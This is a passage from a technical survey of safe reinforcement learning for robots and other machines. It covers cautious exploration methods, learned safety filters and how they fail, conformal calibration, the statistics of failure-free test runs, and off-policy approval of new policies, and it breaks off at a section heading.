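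Gaussian processes are hard to use with camera images or millions of records, so larger systems usually rely on an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar near the records and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions can serve as $\sigma$. Eisele and colleagues use seven networks, each of which also estimates the random noise, to keep noise separate from uncertainty due to missing data. Engineers can rescale the spread to match errors on real data, but nothing guarantees that the resulting range contains the real system's behavior, since all the networks can be wrong in the same way.

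### From SafeOpt to ActSafe

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned the principle into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It tunes a few numbers, such as the settings of a controller, when each trial returns a score that must stay above a safety threshold. After every trial, SafeOpt finds the settings whose score clears the threshold even at the bottom of its confidence interval. Among these, it considers settings that might turn out to be the best and "expanders", whose measurement might prove further settings safe, and it tries the one whose score is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach safely, and tested it on synthetic data, movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation.

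The original algorithm needed a known limit on how fast the score can change, like the 3 m in the cart example. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped this requirement and used the Gaussian process alone to estimate which settings are safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the approach to several safety limits at once. These methods work on real robots, but they treat a whole run as one trial and can tune only a few numbers, while a neural network policy has thousands or more.

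A learner that moves from state to state also has to avoid getting stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore adds a state to the safe set only if the learner can safely both reach it and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same two conditions when actions have random outcomes. It keeps one set of states that are safe under pessimistic assumptions and another of states that might be safe, and uses both to choose where to collect data.

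In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) applied the principle to a neural network policy for a machine with continuous motion. Their safe region is a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which the policy always brings the machine to a target state without leaving the set. To find one, they use a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a value, like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If every step from below a certain height leads to a lower point, the machine can never rise above that height.

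The algorithm looks for a policy that makes a Lyapunov function decrease under every model in the confidence set, over as large a region as possible. This region consists of the states where the function is below a chosen level. The algorithm then collects data at the most uncertain state and action from which the machine is still sure to land inside the region. If exploration reaches the boundary, the current policy takes over. With high probability, the machine never leaves the true region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, the region is at least as large as one the same steps could have found with almost exact knowledge of the system.

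They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it back up past a certain angle. The starting model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. The test used $\beta=2$ instead of the much larger theoretical value, so the confidence level applied to each state separately, not to all states together.

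This method scales poorly because it checks the states on a grid. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 grid points, while the 17 variables of a simulated walker give $10^{34}$. According to Wendl and colleagues, the method also needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaces the region of states with a set of policies. A policy belongs to the set if its expected cost stays within the budget even under the worst plausible model. In the first stage, the learner ignores its task and chooses the safe policy whose run will pass through the most model uncertainty. In the second, it pursues the task within the enlarged set. The first stage is needed because a learner that seeks only reward may never collect the data that would prove a better policy safe. For example, a cart with a reliable route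 around a ramp may never drive close enough to collect data showing that the ramp is safe to use.

ActSafe has a guarantee similar to SafeOpt's. With high probability, every episode stays within the safety budget, and after finitely many episodes the policy is nearly the best that safe expansion can reach. In simulation, a version with Gaussian processes used none of this budget over ten episodes of exploring with a pendulum and with a cart and pole. Versions that ignored model uncertainty earned more reward but broke the safety limits. With camera images and an ensemble, ActSafe had far fewer violations than earlier methods. This version first practiced for 200,000 steps in which violations did not count, because an ensemble with random weights cannot estimate danger usefully.

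### SOOPER: when the fallback policy takes over

ActSafe has to finish exploring before it pursues the task, so it may perform badly for a long time. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, does both at once and relies on a fallback policy to stay within the budget.

Before each action, the program estimates what the rest of the run will cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. Ideally it would compute this cost under the worst model in the confidence set, but finding that model is too hard. The program instead uses the average prediction and adds a charge for model uncertainty at every future step:

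$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\big(c_k + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

Wendl and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst model. SPiDR adds a similar penalty where its simulators' predictions differ. In SOOPER, the uncertainty comes from a model that keeps learning from the real system, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

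Let $C_t$ be the cost that the run has already incurred, with later costs discounted, and let $d$ be the budget. The task policy may act at step $t$ only if

$$C_t + \gamma^{t} Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The task policy acts as long as the amount of the budget already used, plus the pessimistic forecast for its proposed action, stays within the budget. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the run has used 4, and the forecast, discounted to the start of the run, is 5. The total is 9, so the task policy continues. Later the run has used 6 and the forecast for the next proposed action is again 5, which brings the total to 11, so the fallback takes over. The run can still stay within budget because the forecast of 5 was for the rejected action. If the fallback's own action has a forecast of 3, the expected total is 9.

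The rule works because each approved action leaves enough of the budget for the fallback policy to take over at the next step. It also lets the machine enter states that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as the remaining budget covers the cost. But costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero the condition can never hold, and the fallback would act at every step. SOOPER therefore cannot by itself enforce a rule that a machine must never enter a certain state.

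### Practising inside the learned model

The task policy trains on runs generated by the learned dynamics model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A run ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback, and the policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state. Suppose the fallback would earn a further reward of 7, while a safe but faster route would earn 12. An action that triggers the fallback then earns 5 less than the faster route, so training steers the policy towards that route.

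In simulated tests, a version that did not end practice runs this way kept incurring high costs because the policy never learned that its proposals were triggering the fallback.

The reward used in practice also includes a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. This sends the real machine to places where it will collect useful data, while the switching rule limits the risk. After each real episode, the program refits the model, recomputes the pessimistic forecast and trains the task policy again. As uncertainty falls, the forecasts fall too, and the fallback acts less often.

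The fallback policy can also serve as the starting point for the task policy. In one simulated navigation task, policies trained from scratch did not learn to reach a small target within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback available. SOOPER succeeded by starting from a policy that could already reach a larger target.

### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Besides a well-calibrated model, it assumes that:

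- random disturbances are independent of each other and follow a bell curve of fixed width;
- the next state, the reward and the cost change gradually with the state and action, at no more than known rates;
- the system is regular enough for a Gaussian process to learn from limited data, with a known bound on its complexity;
- the fallback policy keeps within the budget under every model in the initial confidence set, and from any state costs no more than the best policy that respects the budget.

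Under the same assumptions, the second theorem shows that the total regret relative to that best policy grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much information the system can still yield. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the bound on the average regret per episode would halve each time the number of episodes quadrupled. If $\Gamma$ grows faster than roughly the seventh root of $N$, that bound does not shrink. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy at the end of learning, whereas this one also limits the reward lost during learning.

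Engineers rarely know these rates and bounds for a real machine. Wendl and colleagues also used ensembles in their experiments, and the proofs cover an ensemble only if it is well-calibrated. The bell-curve assumption seems to matter least. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within budget even when random disturbances altered each command by up to a quarter of its maximum.

### The race-car experiment

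Wendl and colleagues then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car. The car received 60 commands a second and had to reach a target behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a simulator that engineers had built from the car's physics. In five training runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

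In a second version, the researchers trained a cautious fallback policy only on recordings of real driving, which comprised 25,000 steps, or about ten minutes. SOOPER again improved on it in five runs without exceeding the budget. This version still relied indirectly on a physics simulator, because the policy that drove the car during the recording had learned in one. A cautious human driver could perhaps have collected the data instead.

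These experiments are good evidence that a real machine can improve substantially by trial and error while its average cost stays limited, and that ten minutes of real records can supply the starting policy. They are weak evidence about rare accidents. The cost counted leaving the arena and the energy of each impact, so the car could touch a tyre gently and stay under the limit. Five runs are also too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand. Each episode began with a reset, which is easy for a toy car but impossible for a chemical plant in operation.

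### A filter that avoids failure and uncertainty

The method of Eisele and colleagues, called Dyna-SAuR, uses a learned filter instead of a fallback policy. It calls a state and action *certain* if the uncertainty of the ensemble's prediction is below a threshold, and the filter has to keep the machine where it is both certain and free of failure. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. The program fits the ensemble to all the real data collected so far.
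2. It trains a new filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter has to correct the previous task policy as well as random commands, and training continues until the filter stops improving.
3. It trains a new task policy behind the filter, partly in the learned model and partly in the real environment.
4. It adds the new real data, typically 40,000 steps, to the records, which enlarges the certain region for the next round.

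In the second step, the filter earns 1 for every step inside the permitted region. If the machine leaves the region, the run ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A run that ends after $T$ steps is then worth

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is −100 for immediate failure, 0 for failure after about 69 steps and close to 100 for a very long run. The filter divides allowed from forbidden actions with a plane, and a small penalty for blocking actions encourages it to forbid no more than necessary. Many practice runs start 10 to 100 steps before an earlier failure, where a correction might still help.

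In the simulated tests mentioned earlier, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than three other methods, and at most one per training run on the cart with a pole. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart and about as much as the best on the walker. A learner that ignored safety earned more reward on both tasks.

Failures were counted only after the initial data had been collected. Collecting it took 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on the walker, which is about eleven hours of walking at a hundred steps a second. The researchers used a stabilising controller and replaced every other action with a random one. The walker's controller was a reinforcement learning policy already partly trained in the simulator. The other methods were trained for equally long before counting began, so the comparison is fair. But the hundredfold reduction in failures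 does not show that a real walker could get through the whole process with few falls, because someone would first need a controller that keeps it upright even when half its actions are random.

Dyna-SAuR is designed to prevent every failure but has no proof that it will, while SOOPER has a safety proof that relies on strong assumptions and covers only the average cost.

### Checking a policy against every sampled model

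SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty can make it more cautious than the worst plausible model would justify, and its exploration bonus needs careful tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, replaces both. Its algorithm draws several complete models from the Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it stays under the budget by at least a small margin in all of them. As data arrive, the algorithm trims each sampled model to fit the current confidence set.

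Domain randomisation, by contrast, averages over its models, so a policy could pass even if it crashed the cart whenever the simulated brakes were among the weakest 1%. If the policy instead has to pass with each of 300 randomly drawn brakes, the chance that at least one comes from that 1% is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

The safety proof uses the same calculation. If each sampled model has probability $p$ of being close enough to the real system, the program needs about $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$ samples to include at least one close match with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, that is 299 models when $p=0.01$ and about 3 million when $p$ is one in a million. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that the required number can be large, but reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

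This approach replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that each policy pass through at least a set amount of model uncertainty. The program picks the highest-reward policy among the safe ones that meet this requirement. If the best policy for the task is already informative enough, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy can meet it, little remains to learn within the safe set, and exploration stops. On a simulated pendulum, this approach found a good policy sooner than ActSafe.

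A version with an ensemble also ran on a real race car at 60 commands a second. It started from recorded real trajectories and, in three training runs, earned more reward than its starting policy while staying within the cost limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs during training. This supports checking the ensemble's individual estimates, though three runs are few. Like SOOPER, the method limits only the expected cost and needs a reset after each episode.

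### Where widening stalls

Even with unlimited trials, a cautious learner may never find the best safe policy. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest region the learner could establish as safe by starting from a known safe point, adding everything that can be proved safe from there, and repeating this without end. This region can be much smaller than the full safe region. For example, a fan might run safely below 900 and above 1,200 revolutions per minute but shake dangerously in between. A learner that raises the speed gradually will stop at 900, even if the most efficient speed is 1,500. The machine with two identical levers is the extreme case, because no safe action reveals anything about either lever.

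Sometimes two safe regions appear separate only because the learner's safety margin closes off a narrow passage between them, which more precise models can reopen. If the regions are truly separate, the learner has to jump from one to the other. *GoSafe* (2021) tries settings outside the known safe region and stops the trial early if the machine gets close to the edge of the states from which it can recover. It can reach distant safe regions this way, but only if the danger builds up slowly enough for the machine to recover. An engineer could use this method to test the fan at 1,500 only if the fan can pass through the dangerous speeds without damage.

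A large number of state variables is the more common obstacle. Suppose one measurement is informative about a tenth of the range of each variable. It then covers a ten-thousandth of the possible states of a cart with a pole, which has four variables, but only one part in $10^{17}$ for a walker with 17. The problem is less severe in practice because a real machine visits only a small fraction of these states, but it still shows in the results of Eisele and colleagues. On the cart, the certain region spread far beyond the initial data and the reward rose steadily. On the walker, the region grew less and the reward stayed almost flat. The walker's final policy did learn a gait absent from the initial data, but Eisele and colleagues name efficient expansion in high-dimensional systems as a limitation of their method. For a complex robot, the quality of the initial data may therefore determine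 most of what it can safely learn.

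## How a learned filter fails and how much testing would reveal it

Careful exploration keeps a machine safe only if its estimates of danger are right. A learned filter can let a dangerous action through (a *miss*) or block a safe one (a *false alarm*). A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. A filter can also detect the danger in time but hand control to a fallback policy that fails to avert it.

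### Too little data near the edge

Careful operators stay away from the edge of the viable set, so their records contain the least information about the states where the filter has to be most accurate. This gap is especially hard to spot in filters that work from camera images. In these filters, a network called an *encoder* compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a learned dynamics model predicts how an action will change these numbers. Together, the two networks form a *world model*, which generates the runs used to train the safety critic.

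*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car's world model that was trained on data with no drives into a forbidden zone. When the model predicted such a drive, the predicted car suddenly jumped out of the zone to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions rates the zone as harmless.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats strong disagreement between several prediction networks as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR does. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 attempts, the arm failed in 41% without a filter, in 30% with an ordinary image-based filter and in 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened about five times as often as the ordinary filter, and 8% of attempts ended unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary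 filter. The researchers also used a real arm playing Jenga to replay 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary filter.

The critic can also lack data on the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic often trains only on the actions of its own cautious policy. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic learns little about dragging one along a table, which the task policy may propose. *FAITH* reduces this problem by training its critic on the task policy's runs as well as the cautious policy's.

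### When all the networks are wrong together

UNISafe relies on disagreement between networks, so it misses errors they share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's program instead measures the prediction error at every step, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. The program uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter evaluates the action by the most dangerous latent state within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

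The method was also tested on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded commands with four different filters. When the world model received images that were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had fewer failures, but the arm often stalled.

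With this method, the program becomes more cautious only after it makes a wrong prediction. For example, a cart that detects ice by sliding on it must still be far enough from the wall to stop.

### Blind spots that training finds

Suppose a filter wrongly allows full speed on one short stretch of floor near the wall. If the reward favours quick arrival, training will lead the task policy to use that stretch. A mistake that is rare in test data can therefore occur on every run. Training in a simulator likewise leads a policy to exploit the simulator's optimistic errors.

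In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured how much a filter's accuracy can change when the policy changes. Their filter uses a learned dynamics model and adds a safety margin meant to cover the model's error at 95% of steps. The margin met that target for the policy that had collected the data, but for policies trained by reinforcement learning, coverage fell to as low as 3% on simulated drones.

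The policy that collected the data had varied its actions very little, so the state almost fully determined the action, and the fitting procedure could not separate their effects. In one model, the estimated effect of one of the drone's four motors had the wrong sign. When the researchers added much more random variation to the actions during data collection, typical coverage on the drones rose to between 88% and 96%. On a real drone, though, larger random actions also make a loss of control more likely. Recalculating the margin without improving the model made the margin 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors had too little force to satisfy it reliably.

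These results show that trained policies often end up where a filter is inaccurate, but not that the inaccuracy leads them there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends training the policy with the same filter it will run with, which removes one source of unfamiliar behaviour. But this training can also lead the policy to find unsafe actions that the filter fails to block, so the filter needs fresh data from the policy it will supervise.

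### Missing and late information

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a real robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a learned filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With both an ordinary and a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials, because ordinary images reveal little about temperature.

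The researchers addressed this problem by training the world model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter needed only an ordinary camera and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not determine the temperature reliably, so it lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary.

An encoder can also discard information that the camera does supply. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder did not preserve it. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter distinguished none of the pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's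 training raised the share it distinguished to only 10%, while a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone reached 86%. The ball reached 39% of the reachable goals with the original encoder and 72% with the separate encoder, the same as without a filter.

Delay makes accurate information out of date. If a distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, a cart moving toward a wall at 2 m/s is 0.4 m closer to it than the reading indicates. Kushwaha and Biron delayed each action by one step in two tasks where a cart balances a pole, and 93% of episodes became unsafe in one task and 100% in the other. This happened even when they replaced the filter's learned model with a nearly exact physical one that did not include the delay.

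*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) accounts for sensor delay by calculating every place a moving object could have reached, given its maximum speed and acceleration, the measurement error and the delay. The robot arm continues only if it can still stop safely. The safety guarantee depends on correct limits for all these quantities.

### Wear and extra weight

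As brakes wear, a filter learned when they were new can brake too late, just as a filter learned in a simulator with overly strong brakes would. If the cart's maximum deceleration falls from 1 to 0.9 m/s², a filter that still waits until the cart is 2 m from the wall to apply full brakes will let it hit the wall on every approach at 2 m/s, no matter how many times the cart stopped successfully with new brakes.

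Kushwaha and Biron made their simulated drone 5% heavier, and it fell below the minimum altitude in every episode of both three-dimensional flight tasks. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% above or below the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used half of the spare thrust. An accurate model of the original drone did not prevent these failures.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, continually adjust the filter while the machine runs by changing the threshold at which the fallback policy takes over. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. But their method measures the critic's errors partly against the critic's own later estimates. When Cao and Bansal tested it in the slippery zone, the measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. Adapting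 the filter also doesn't increase the force the motors can produce, so a machine needs spare braking or thrust as well.

### A failure definition that omits a danger

A filter protects only against the failures its designer has defined. In six simulated tasks, Kushwaha and Biron's main method never broke a limit that its filter enforced. But in the two 3D drone tasks, it broke other limits, such as those on speed and angle, in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as a learner with no filter did.

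Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) proved in *When are safety filters safe?* that enforcing one limit can make the rest of the system unstable. In one of their examples, a filter keeps a pole on a cart within 60 degrees of upright. To stop a leaning pole from falling further, the filter has to keep pushing the cart in the direction of the lean, so the cart drifts along the track. The pole stays within its limit, but a real cart would eventually run out of track.

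A simpler example shows why this happens. Let $\eta$ be a quantity that the filter does not protect. When the protected quantities are steady, it changes at the rate

$$\dot\eta = a\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu, \qquad \mu \ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ measures how far the action exceeds the filter's minimum requirement. If $a=-1$, $\eta$ settles at a fixed value when $\mu$ is constant. If $a=1$ and $\eta$ starts above zero, it grows without limit, because no allowed $\mu$ can push it down. The original controller had stabilised the whole system in both cases. In this example, the filter intervened even where the original controller would have respected the limit, because it also restricted how fast the protected quantity could approach that limit.

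Choi and colleagues recommend checking that the allowed actions can keep the unprotected quantities stable, and choosing corrections that do so. Such corrections stopped the cart with the pole from drifting, provided the filter let the pole approach its limit quickly enough. In the simpler example with $a=1$, no such correction exists unless the machine has a second control. The check requires equations of motion, which are often unavailable where engineers want a learned filter. Engineers without these equations can at least record every measurable quantity during tests, including those the filter does not protect.

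A filter can also make a system circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place, according to Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. To avoid this, they tune the controller and filter together, so far only for linear systems. A filter's corrections can also push a policy into states it never trained on. In simulated tests by Römer and colleagues, a policy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 91% of attempts without a filter, but in only 4% with a filter that steered the robot arm away from moving objects. When the arm instead braked along its planned path, the policy succeeded about 70% of the time.

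### What calibration can guarantee

Predictions are *calibrated* if their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about one in five actions rated 20% likely to fail should fail. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle of rice. Using only a camera, their model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the motions that caused one.

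*Conformal prediction* corrects for such errors by choosing the filter's threshold from recorded cases. To limit misses to a share $\delta$ of dangerous actions, engineers collect $n$ dangerous examples that played no part in training. They sort these by the danger score that the filter gives them, and set the threshold at the score in position

$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor,$$

counting from the lowest and rounding down. The filter then blocks every action that scores at least this much. Mootz and colleagues used 598 dangerous examples and $\delta=0.02$, so the threshold was the 11th lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. Its chance of scoring below the threshold is therefore at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

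Calibration works even with a poor critic, but the filter then has to block many safe actions. After calibration, Kim and colleagues' camera-only filter let 14% of full bottles spill, close to the target of 12%. It also stopped the robot from tilting 82% of the empty bottles, compared with 40% when the robot also had a touch sensor.

The guarantee covers an average over all dangerous actions, so a filter can meet it and still miss many dangerous actions of one kind. In the maze, the filter with the original encoder missed 1.8% of dangerous actions overall but 15% of those where the block caused the danger.

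A guarantee for single decisions also weakens over a whole run. Suppose a run has 600 decisions and the chance of any error in it must stay below 5%. The simplest proof requires an error rate of at most one in 12,000 per decision, and conformal prediction then needs at least 11,999 calibration examples.

The most serious problem for reinforcement learning is that the calibration examples have to come from the same source as the new cases. A new policy proposes different actions and reaches different states, so the old ranking no longer applies. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so their guarantee does not cover the actions a planner chooses. Recalibrating changes the threshold, which changes the machine's behaviour and therefore the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. *Who Moved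 My Distribution?* (2025) describes how other agents add to the problem by reacting to the new behaviour. For example, drivers may cut in more often ahead of a car that has become more cautious.

One remedy is to limit each change to the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds how much a policy update can worsen the score and allows for that amount in the next guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a known safe one. If no action becomes more than twice as likely, the risk of harm from a single decision can at most double, but over ten decisions in a row the risk can grow by a factor of up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical question answering and molecule design, not on robots.

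*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Huriot and colleagues and Cao and Bansal both use, recalibrates at every step. In Cao and Bansal's version, the program chooses a radius that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past prediction errors would have stayed within. It then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. An error that is too large makes later radii larger, and a run of small errors lets them shrink. Over a long time, the share of errors outside the radius approaches the target $\alpha$, even if the system changes.

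The guarantee is weak over a short run. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, to exclude unrealistic states from the filter's calculations. With their settings for the real arm, the theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that at most 62% of errors exceed the radius in a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds. Even this assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true if the filter never intervened in those. The good results on the arm are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

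### How much a clean test record proves

The race cars in the exploration experiments received 60 commands a second, or 216,000 an hour. At that rate, a filter that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong would make about 22 mistakes an hour. Many do no harm, because the proposed action was safe anyway or the next check came in time. But mistakes tend to come in groups, since consecutive images are nearly the same. Twenty-two mistakes in a row last about 0.37 seconds, in which a cart at 2 m/s travels 0.73 m.

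Tests of whole runs avoid the need to judge each mistake. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for small $n$ the exact formula is better than $3/n$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the values for 20 and 50 trials:

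| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Wendl and colleagues trained each version of their race car five times without exceeding its budget, but five runs alone cannot rule out that the method exceeds the budget in 45% of runs. The three race-car runs in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* cannot rule out a rate of 63%. These experiments show that the methods can work on hardware, but they give only a very rough idea of how often the methods fail. Kim and colleagues report similar uncertainty for their calibrated filter, which let rice spill in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. The true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%.

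The episodes in a training run share the same car, floor and learned filter, so they are not independent tests of the method. *Physical AI* warns that separate robot trials can also depend on one another if they share equipment or operators. If all 300 failure-free trials took place on one dry floor, they provide almost no evidence about a wet one.

Kushwaha and Biron test the complete system by running the frozen policy and filter together in new episodes. To conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe, they allow one unsafe episode in 100, four in 200 or eight in 300. The test needs no assumption about the learned model, but its result applies only to that policy and filter under the test conditions.

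Simulation can somewhat reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), pairing real and simulated trials saves up to a quarter of the real ones if their results are strongly correlated. It saves none if the correlation is near zero, as it was for the safety violations in Peng and colleagues' tests. Detailed scores can save more. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing a difference between policies takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. Engineers could record how much room the cart had left when it stopped, although estimating the chance of a crash from those distances requires further assumptions.

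The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur independently at a constant rate. The warehouse cart in the earlier example had 0.005 collisions per hour after further training. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, it would have to run for $3/0.005 = 600$ hours without a collision. But a cart with exactly that rate averages three collisions in 600 hours and has only a 5% chance of none, so a cart has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. Fifty carts working eight hours a day can collect 600 hours in a day and a half, but their hours can be combined only if they all use the same policy and filter. If either changes during the test, the hours already collected no longer describe the system in use.

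## How a changed policy is tested and approved before it acts

The warehouse cart had to run for 600 hours without a collision to show that one combination of policy and filter was safe enough. A learner may produce a new policy every day, and testing each one on the warehouse floor would mean running it before anyone has shown it to be safe. Engineers can instead use records of the current policy to estimate how the new one would behave.

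### Judging one policy from another's records

Suppose the cart's current policy chooses at random between braking early and late, each with probability 0.5. Early braking never causes a collision and late braking causes one in 10% of runs, so the cart collides in 5% of all runs. A new policy would brake late with probability 0.6. To predict its collision rate, engineers can use *importance weighting*, which counts each recorded run with late braking as 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 runs and each run with early braking as 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 runs. The weighted collision rate is 1.2 × 5% = 6%, the rate the new policy would have.

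When a run contains many decisions, the weights multiply. The weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The brakes and the floor don't appear in the formula because they respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Engineers therefore need no simulator for this calculation, only the two policies' probabilities for each recorded action.

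However, the weights can become extreme. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old one with 0.5, the weight is 1.2 per step and $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ after 20 steps. If the old policy chooses between two equally likely actions at each step, it produces this sequence in only about one run in a million, but that run counts as 38. In this example, an estimate from weighted records needs roughly $1.04^T$ times as many runs of $T$ steps as a direct test of the new policy, which is about twice as many for 20 steps, 50 times as many for 100 steps and $10^{17}$ times as many for 1,000 steps. The method is therefore feasible for long tasks only if the new policy differs very little from the old one at each step.

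The old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one might take, which limits what engineers can learn about a safety filter. If the filter stays the same, they can treat it as part of the machine and use the records to judge a new task policy behind it. But the records can't show whether a more permissive filter would be safe, because they don't include what happens after the actions that the current filter always blocks.

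### Earlier tests

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical approval rule from the early years of this research. For each candidate policy, a program estimates the total reward $V$ and its standard error $\sigma$, then computes the cautious value $V - C\sigma$. It chooses the candidate with the highest cautious value, or keeps the current policy if no candidate beats it. A smaller $C$ makes the rule less safe. In a test with a simulated car on a hill, plain importance weighting improved the policy much less than a version that also used a fitted estimate of future reward, mainly because plain weighting could not accept policies very different from the current one.

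Also in 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced *high-confidence policy improvement*, which deploys a candidate only if a confidence bound on its performance passes a threshold. In 2019, Thomas and other colleagues extended such tests to more general safety requirements and called the resulting methods *Seldonian algorithms*. Tangri and Calliess point out that these tests fix the amount of data in advance and that each guarantee covers only one test. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, then 20 independent tests of unsafe policies have a 64% chance of approving at least one.

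### How Dejavu scores a candidate

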